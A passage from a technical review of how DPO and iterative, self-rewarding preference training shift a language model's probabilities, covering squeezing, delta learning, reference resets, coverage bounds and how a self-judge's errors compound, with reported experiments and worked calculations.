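| After one step against A | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Rejecting C also halves the probability of B, and the probability they both lose goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains it. The remaining options tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected option is rarer. A step against B more than halves the probability of C, so a rare good answer can become less likely because of a comparison that did not include it. Rejecting A, the most likely option, has the mildest effect, and B and C both gain a little.

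This gives self-generated data an advantage. If a developer drew the rejected option at random from the model's own distribution, the changes in score would cancel on average. B's score rises by 0.09 whenever A or C is rejected and falls by 0.91 whenever B is rejected. B is rejected 9% of the time, so the expected change is zero. Rejected answers from another source may mostly be options to which the model assigns low probability, and then nothing offsets the squeeze. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains part of the benefit of on-policy DPO this way.

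A real preference pair also has a chosen answer, which can remove the effect. The two answers share the same text up to the first token where they differ, so at that token the upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one act on the same probabilities. With fixed features, the terms in p_i then cancel, and only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change. After that token, the answers continue from different texts, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

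Experiments tested for squeezing in open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, the experiments tracked answers that were not in the training data, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected answers. As DPO continued, nearly all of these answers became less likely. The probability of reworded chosen answers fell more slowly than that of reworded rejected ones, so the preference carried over to unseen wordings, but only as a smaller drop in probability.

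Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability had gone by recording, at every position in each chosen answer, the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The model had become much more confident in its top-ranked tokens, which were not necessarily the ones in the chosen answers.

They also tested a remedy in which the model learned to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely when DPO pushed them down. With Qwen1.5-1.8B and ChatGPT as the judge, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against the usual procedure when tested before DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the latter figure was 60%. These results support the squeezing explanation, although the extra imitation also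 changes the model in other ways. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to directions in which the loss is sharply curved, and proposes using an existing training method that penalises such curvature.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the outcome differently, as *dispersion* onto answers absent from the preference data. They built a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in any pair. The eight answers in the data each started with a probability of 0.12, to imitate the model's own samples. During DPO, the chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen answers gained. Dispersion was more severe when the answers in the data each started at 0.02, to imitate data from another source.

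Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the slope of the loss with respect to a rejected answer's probability grows as that answer becomes rare. If it is 100 times less likely than the chosen answer, its slope is 100 times steeper. But this imbalance appears because they measure slopes in raw probability. In the DPO gradient above, both log-probabilities have the same weight, and Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are also similar in size. We also can't tell from their small network whether probability spreads widely or is squeezed into the likeliest answers. When the eight answers in the data start at 0.02 each, the two unseen answers share the remaining 0.84, so squeezing would favour them too.

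The effect was much weaker in a full-sized model trained on its own samples. Yan and colleagues drew eight answers from Baichuan2-33B for each problem in a set of competition mathematics questions, had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The average log-probability per token fell from −0.360 to −0.363 for chosen answers and from −0.363 to −0.367 for rejected ones. Even that small change would cut the probability of an exact 300-token answer by more than half. Yet the share of test answers that earned full marks rose from 25.7% to 29.9%. The exact wording of a chosen answer can therefore become less likely while correct answers as a group become more likely.

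### When the difference within a pair teaches more than either answer

Shared parameters can also make preference training useful beyond its examples. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push toward preferred answers from its push against rejected ones. It finds that later in training, the push against rejected answers helps shape behaviour outside the training distribution, and suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

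In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They trained it either to imitate answers with a set number of headings or, with DPO, to prefer one number of headings to another.

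| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote about six headings per answer, so training it to imitate answers with three lowered the count, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the count to 81.1, far more than in any training example. Reversing the pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, which rules out a general effect of DPO on formatting. Training on pairs can thus move a model in a direction, here toward more headings, well past every example.

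An answer with 81 headings may well be new by the definition of effective support, since the original model would almost never have produced one. But the original model already used about six headings per answer, and the trained model reached 81 by repeating the same thing. It turned nearly every word into a heading, which was too many to be useful. The model overused a simple feature of style, which doesn't show that training on pairs can teach a skill the model lacks.

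Geng and colleagues then tested general quality by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models answered 50,000 prompts by choosing the most likely token at each step. Because the chosen answers were the larger model's own, none could be better than what it already wrote. The larger model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised training on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, but the gain was small, and the score on one set of reasoning tasks fell from 72.7 to 71.4.

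The headings came from a prepared dataset, and the weaker answers in the second experiment came from another model, so neither experiment used pairs sampled entirely from the model being trained. With self-generated preference data, any such difference between the answers in a pair has to come from variation among the model's own answers, and the judge has to be able to recognise it.

The largest gains came from pairs in which other models wrote both answers. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to prefer answers from a Qwen model with three billion parameters to answers from one with 1.5 billion. Its average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, produced an average of 63.0.

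Average scores can hide subjects on which the chosen answers were better than Tülu's. For example, the larger Qwen model scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, while Tülu scored 31.2. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, provides a clearer test. In this case, the chosen answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the rejected ones from a version with one billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 75.7 and Tülu scored 76.0, yet training on these pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

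Developers already use the method. The DPO stage of the open reasoning model Olmo 3 Think used about 200,000 pairs of this kind, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a random point in d dimensions, and its true label, 0 or 1, depends on which side of a plane it lies on. An ideal direction θ\* defines the plane. A student has its own direction θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ\*. Two teachers, with directions θ_c and θ_r, label every point. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's labels, y_c, and less likely to give the weaker teacher's labels, y_r.

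For a single point, the student's log-probability for a label y is y(θ·x) minus a term that does not depend on y. That term cancels when one label's log-probability is subtracted from the other's, so the update is simply

$$\Delta\theta \propto (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

If the two teachers agree on a point, the student does not change. Averaged over many points, the update moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the chosen and rejected teachers' directions, scaled to length one. Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between these directions and the correct direction, θ\*. The update's component along θ\* is proportional to α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are weak.

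The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. This part does the most harm when it points in the same direction as the student's own errors. That rarely happens by chance when there are many dimensions, because unrelated directions are then nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

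The improvement may be very small. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the best stopping point takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would turn the student entirely towards θ_c − θ_r, where its accuracy would be about 57%, worse than either teacher's. The gain can be larger if the teachers share many of their errors, because shared errors cancel in θ_c − θ_r. The theorem explains how weak pairs can provide a useful direction, but it requires training to stop in time. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the theorem does not establish that a given set of pairs will help one.

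DPO training on some pairs with a clear difference in quality made Tülu worse. This happened when the chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the rejected ones from versions with 32 or 14 billion. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially damaging when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. They do not establish which properties of a difference, besides its size, make it useful.

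## How repeated rounds reach further than one

A single round of preference training can compare only the answers the starting model happens to write. After the update, the model writes somewhat different answers, and a second round can compare those. An answer too rare to turn up in the first round may turn up in a later one if earlier rounds have moved the model towards it.

### The steps of iterative DPO

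Iterative DPO needs a judge that can rank new answers in every round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which developers first fit a preference model to existing ranked pairs. Each round then repeats the sampling, ranking and DPO update described earlier, using the preference model as the judge, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

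Iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO in that work, but it costs more because each round needs new answers and new rankings.

### Keeping the first reference model or resetting it

The developer also has to choose a reference model for each round. They can keep the original model throughout, or reset the reference each round so that movement is measured from the previous round's policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe resetting as the standard choice.

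If every round keeps the first reference, the best policy, q\*, is the same in every round. If one round could find q\* exactly, a second would change nothing. Extra rounds help because real rounds are imperfect and new samples give better information about q\*. More rounds don't raise the limit on how much any answer's probability can grow, which is a factor of e^(R/β).

Resetting moves the target. Kim and colleagues point out that if each round finds its best policy exactly, the exponential factors multiply, and after K rounds the policy is

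$$q_K(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

K rounds give the same result as a single round with β divided by K. In the earlier four-answer example with β = 1, the probability of the rare good answer C would rise from 0.001 to 0.017, 0.198, 0.737 and 0.963 over four rounds. A single round at β = 0.25 also gives 0.963. As the number of rounds grows, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer.

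Kim and colleagues consider this a flaw, because the policy goes past the balance between reward and closeness that β was meant to set. They tested the prediction on REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward instead of rankings and resets its reference each round. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Their corrected version, which subtracts from the reward part of what the policy has already learned, rose from 42.7% to 44.1% over the same rounds. The differences are in the predicted direction but are only about one percentage point.

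There is also an argument for resetting the reference model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) considers pairs whose chosen answer is extremely rare under the first reference model. Suppose the chosen answer starts out a million times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the policy writes the two equally often, their log-ratios differ by log 10⁶, or 13.8. With β = 0.1, the weight ω on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The pair now affects training much less, even though the model still writes the rejected answer as often as the chosen one. Resetting the reference restores the weight to 0.5.

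### An example with 20 features

This idealised example is this report's own calculation, not a published experiment. Suppose a complete answer needs 20 features, and the starting model includes each one independently with probability 0.1. A sample would contain all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰, so no practical number of samples would include a complete answer.

In each round, the model writes a large number of pairs, and the judge keeps whichever answer has more features, choosing at random if they tie. The developer then refits the model so that each feature occurs as often as it did among the winners, still independently of the others. If X and X′ are the numbers of features in the two answers, the new frequency is

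$$p_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{20}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X, X')\big]$$

At the start, an answer has two features on average and a winner has 2.73, so the first round raises the frequency from 0.10 to 0.137. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds completed | Frequency of each feature | Probability of all 20 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 4 | 0.28 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
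| 12 | 0.76 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 29% |

One more round takes the last figure to just over half. After eight rounds, most batches of 100,000 answers would still contain no complete answer, but the model has already made much of the progress needed to write one. In each round, the judge only has to tell a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one.

If the judge instead rewards only complete answers, every pair in the first round is a tie, so the winners are random and the process never starts. The process also fails if the model never includes one of the features. The probabilities of the other 19 can rise almost to one, but the probability of the missing feature stays at zero, and so does the probability of a complete answer.

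The example also makes progress easier by assuming that the features are independent, the judge counts them without error, and refitting is exact. Progress would slow or stop if some features rarely occurred together, or if a feature improved an answer only when several others were present.

In principle, one round could go just as far. If each feature adds 1 to the reward and β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy also gives each feature a frequency of 0.94. But the learner would have to infer from answers with two or three features that the reward keeps rising up to 20 features. In the heading experiment in the previous section, DPO extrapolated like this and produced 81 headings, far too many to be useful. With repeated rounds, the judge has already compared answers with ten features before the model starts to write answers with 15.

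### How coverage improves during training

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier account of why fresh samples help. They compared offline DPO with online RL, which trains on the policy's own samples, scored by a reward model. They asked how well the reference model must cover other policies for each method to work.

Offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no possible policy gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. The proof that it needs this uses three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. DPO can fit the other two almost perfectly and still give probability to the third. If the policy's implied reward for each of the two is too low by only 0.1β, their probabilities add up to 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

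Online RL avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, so the penalty reflects moves to answers outside the data. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most 2R′. The best policy's KL divergence is therefore at most 2R′/β, since otherwise the penalty would exceed the gain. The reference model then needs to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call this local coverage and note that the coefficient can still be very large.

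They also built a hybrid that trains on a fixed set of ranked pairs with DPO but computes a KL penalty on fresh, unranked samples. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Fresh samples therefore provide some of their benefit even without being ranked, although the hybrid still scored below online RL.

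Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model, whereas Kim and colleagues track the coverage of the policy that generates the samples, which changes in every round. In the algorithm they analyse, the current policy generates n pairs, a judge ranks them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The original model remains the reference, so all rounds have the same target, q\*.

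Their proof uses the simplified model from the earlier lower bounds, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. It assumes that:

- the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly;
- some setting of the weights gives q\*;
- every feature varies under q\*;
- coverage changes reasonably smoothly with distance from q\*.

Let r_k be an upper bound on the distance between the weights after round k and the best weights, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of q\*. Then, with high probability,

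$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

where A collects the number of features, the reward scale and other constants. A smaller error gives better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks again. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

With the most pessimistic coverage function allowed, C(r) = e^(2r), a starting distance of 5 and A/n = 1/2,000, the bound on the distance falls to 3.3, 0.62, 0.041 and 0.023 over four rounds. If the starting model had written all the pairs for those four rounds, the same formula would give a bound of about 1.7. With batches a quarter of the size, however, the bound after the first round is 6.6, which is larger than the starting distance and so doesn't guarantee any improvement.

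According to the theorem, offline DPO needs at least about C/ε² pairs in the worst case to reach a target error of ε, where C is the coverage coefficient at the starting distance R. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). Poor coverage therefore adds far fewer pairs online, where C multiplies only a logarithm instead of 1/ε². With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, these bounds give ten million pairs offline and 250,000 online, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

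However, the theorem requires every batch, including the first, to contain at least about C pairs. It explains why learning speeds up once the samples carry some information about the target, but it does not apply to a model whose first batch carries none. This agrees with the worst-case bounds on finding a first good answer.

However, C can be much smaller than the rarity of the best answer suggests. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much each feature varies under the sampling policy compared with the target. In the 20-feature example, each feature has a variance of 0.09 at the start and 0.056 after 16 rounds, so the starting model's coverage coefficient for that later policy is only 0.6. (The theorem's threshold is higher because it takes the worst policy within the starting distance.) If the only feature is whether the answer is complete, the coefficient is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The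 starting model is the same in both cases, but its partial successes count only when the 20 features are measured separately.

Kim and colleagues compared three rounds of online DPO with three passes of offline DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%. Offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, while online DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Their theory also suggests drawing larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

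### Experiments with rare targets and partial credit

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the starting probability and the reward interact. The experiments used RL with verifiable rewards, which draws new samples throughout training and so resembles iterative DPO with very short rounds.

In one task, the model had to produce a particular 14-word film quotation. Each model had three versions. The base version was unmodified. The raised version was fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% the target quotation and 80% other film quotations. The suppressed version was trained against the target until it almost never produced it. A sparse reward was zero unless the answer contained the whole quotation, with a deduction for extra text. A dense reward gave partial credit based on edit distance, the number of single-character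 changes needed to turn the answer into the target.

In the other task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to solve a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five steps worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps were worth more so that the policy would not stop at the easy ones. A correct final answer earned 1, and 118, a known near miss, earned 0.6. Solutions that repeated the same reasoning without making progress lost credit.

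| Task and model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B, base | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B, base | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B, base | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B, base | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
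| AIME problem, base | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME problem, suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the sparse reward, a model learned the quotation from a starting probability of 3.5%, after a plateau of about 40 training steps, but not from 0.5%. Clay and colleagues count the second run as a failure, although its final rate of 10.0% was about 20 times the starting one. The two runs used models of different sizes, but size was not the main obstacle, because the same sparse reward took Qwen3-1.7B to 98.7% once Clay and colleagues had raised its starting probability to 14%.

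Sampling roughly accounts for the gap between 0.5% and 3.5%. A target with a probability of 0.5% appears in about 7% of groups of 16 answers, and one with a probability of 3.5% appears in about 44%. But there is no universal threshold. On the AIME problem, the model started at 3.9%, slightly above the probability that sufficed for the quotation, yet the sparse reward raised it only to about 10%.

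The dense reward made the largest difference there, lifting the same base model from 3.9% to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues report that this model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used to train the raised version. The suppressed version never gave the correct answer, but its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the credit for completing all five steps or for answering 118. The model may therefore have relearned nearly everything except the final number.

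Clay and colleagues show that partial credit can turn an occasional success into a reliable one where a sparse reward stalls. Their results don't support their broader conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model". A target with a starting probability of 0.48% appears in about a quarter of batches of 64 samples, and one with 3.9% appears in more than nine out of ten, so both were already within effective support for a moderately patient developer. When the quotation was missing from all 10,000 test samples, as with the base version of Qwen3-8B, the dense reward failed too.

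The dense reward for the AIME problem also required someone to know the answer and list the steps in advance, and Clay and colleagues trained and tested on that single problem. They also found that training with the dense reward sometimes produced the exact quotation less often than training with the sparse one, probably because partial credit already gave near misses high scores.

### Gains shrink and errors build up

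A developer could repeat the cycle for as long as it helps, but the gains usually shrink after a few rounds. Kim and colleagues' three rounds of online DPO added 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points.

Some slowing is unavoidable, since a round can improve the model only by as much as the winners differ from the average answer. In the 20-feature example, each round adds about 0.06 to a feature's frequency when it is near one half, but only 0.03 once it has reached 0.94, because most answers then have nearly all the features.

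*BideDPO* (2025), which applies iterative DPO to image generation, reports improvement up to the third round and a slight decline in the fourth. It suggests that performance fell because the model had begun to fit the quirks of its own data and of the automatic scorer. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite computer-checked proofs, for example to make them shorter. They mixed new samples with earlier ones in every round to prevent collapse and allow steady improvement over many rounds.

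The compounding formula shows how a judge's quirks could build up. Suppose the reference resets each round and the judge's reward in round k is wrong by e_k(y). After K perfectly solved rounds, the exponent is

$$\frac{K\,r(y) + e_1(y) + \dots + e_K(y)}{\beta}$$

If the judge's errors are independent from round to round, their sum over K rounds grows roughly with √K while the true reward grows with K, so the errors partly average out. If the judge makes the same error every time, the total error grows as fast as the reward.

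Fu and Xue measured the effect of random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, resetting the reference each round. They also tried a merged reference, which averages the parameters of all the policies so far using weights fitted to the preference data. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO.

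| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Every round helped when the labels were clean, but with only 10% of the pairs swapped, the third round undid part of the second round's gain. The averaging argument is therefore too optimistic for real training, perhaps because an early mistake also changes which answers the model writes later. The merged reference helped even with clean labels, so noise cannot be the only problem with resetting. A run that kept the first reference model would have tested resetting more directly, but Fu and Xue did not include one.

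Clay and colleagues trained the open model OLMo 3 with rewards drawn at random, which carried no information about the quality of its answers. When they used 100 mathematics prompts, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its general knowledge scores fell only slightly. Training on 10,000 varied prompts damaged all the abilities they measured. Repeated updates can thus change a model substantially even when the reward doesn't favor any particular behavior.

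Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied how a trait can grow over repeated rounds of training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran DPO with the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's answers as rejected. This imitates users who always prefer the newer model. The trait usually grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round started from the previous model and used it as the reference. It mostly stayed level or faded when each round started again from the original model. The experiment changed the starting model and the reference together, so it does not show which matters more. The data was also only partly on-policy, because the rejected answers came from an older model.

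A rising score can also hide damage elsewhere. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity, using up to six rounds of DPO and resetting the reference each time. With Qwen3-4B reading the activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| | Before DPO | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
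| Score for recovered information (0 to 1) | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Highly repetitive outputs | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Average length in words | 29 | 41 | 48 |

An output counted as highly repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences were repeats. Zhao, He and colleagues had excluded such outputs from the chosen answers, yet repetition still grew. Training may have amplified milder repetition that passed the filter, or it may have changed answers outside the pairs, as the previous section described. The researchers kept the round with the best validation score, but that was the fourth round, so this did not screen out the repetition.

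## Where the ranking comes from, and what changes when the model judges itself

The ranking is what brings outside information into a round of training, since anyone who has the model's parameters could draw the samples. Each time a person or an answer checker chooses between two answers, the choice can add at most one bit of new information. A reward model adds less than it may seem to, because its scores contain only what it learned from its own training data. If the model ranks its own answers, no outside information enters, and the model can improve only if it judges answers better than it writes them.

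### Judging can be easier than writing

Many problems seem to be easier to check than to solve, a property researchers call the *generation–verification gap*. Checking a completed sudoku takes a few minutes, for example, while solving one can take an hour. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this gap to explain why on-policy data helps. Fitting a reward model to human comparisons and using it to rank the policy's own samples usually works better than training the policy on the comparisons directly with DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model adds no human judgements, and Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

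They reproduced the puzzle on a summarisation task with the Pythia models. They trained a policy with offline DPO, then trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons and from the same starting checkpoint. The policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and they gave it another round of DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, without any new human comparisons. As they reduced the share of the data used, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead of offline DPO.

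Their explanation is that a good reward model can be simpler than a good policy, so the same comparisons can train it more accurately. The reward model's rankings of fresh samples then pass this knowledge on to the policy. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimisation easier.

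If the explanation is right, the benefit of sampling should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. They then ranked full summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would need to have learned the human summary, and a model that had learned the summary could also write it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although further offline training still raised the score slightly.

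The two-word result could also arise because a fixed dataset covers short answers more easily. The ROUGE-L test does not have this problem. But both tests concern summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against the explanation they favour than against the alternatives.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In these experiments the judge was a separate network that had learned from human comparisons. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to judge them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, and they kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

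Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times, and the three scores were averaged. The scoring prompt offered up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal.

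Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as the first of their three iterations, so the experiment had only two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

| | Before DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
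| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became better at writing and slightly better at judging, without new human rankings. But most of its skill as a judge came from the initial examples. Without them, it agreed with people on only 65.1% of pairs. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more, since a different five-point prompt reduced that agreement to 26.6%. Yuan and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the process was not completely closed.

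The win rates probably overstate the improvement. Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings. But the researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

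### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the concern that progress will stall if the model improves at writing answers but not at judging them. It adds a third role, in which the same model compares two of its own verdicts on an answer. The model writes seven answers per prompt and 11 verdicts on each. For the answer whose scores vary most, it compares the verdicts in pairs, in both orders because it may favour whichever comes first. DPO then trains the model on pairs of verdicts as well as pairs of answers. To stop answers from getting longer, the method picks a short answer as chosen and a long one as rejected among those with similar scores.

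With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on scoring examples before the first round accounts for 2.6 points of that gain. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. The model trained on pairs of verdicts only in the first two rounds.

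Other variants change what the model judges or how it ranks answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. DICE (2024) starts with a model already trained with DPO and ranks new answers without a written verdict, using β log ρ(y), the reward implied by how far training has raised each answer's probability. Swamy and colleagues found that choosing among a DPO policy's samples by this implied reward raised the win rate, but that a separate reward model ranked the samples considerably better.

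### How a judge's errors feed back

When one network both writes answers and judges them, a bad update can harm both skills. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate the judge must be to avoid this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding training raised the GPT-5-scored quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

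Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of the model's correct verdicts. Flipping 5% shrank the gain to 0.3 points, flipping 10% turned it into a loss of 6.1 points, and flipping 15% led to a loss of 13.3 points. When they instead corrected some of the wrong verdicts, quality rose to 95.6%.

To find out how much of the damage came from the judge getting worse, they repeated the runs with a judge frozen at its starting state. The first update was the same in both versions. With 15% of correct verdicts flipped, quality fell a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds when the model kept judging itself, but only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. The wrong labels did some harm directly, but nearly all the later harm came from the feedback between writing and judging.

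Self-rewarding training can fail without any tampering. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with GPT-5 on 71.8% of verdicts at the start, and three ordinary rounds of training cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. The agreement needed depends on the model and the task, so the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B is not a general rule. Measuring agreement also requires the outside judge that self-rewarding training is meant to replace.

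### Sharpening towards the model's own favourite

Written verdicts are hard to analyse mathematically. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) therefore study a simpler self-judge, which scores an answer by its log-probability under the starting model, π₀:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

They use *sharpening* for any process that moves a model towards answers it rates highly itself. With this reward, the aim is to make the model reliably give its most probable complete answer, y\*.

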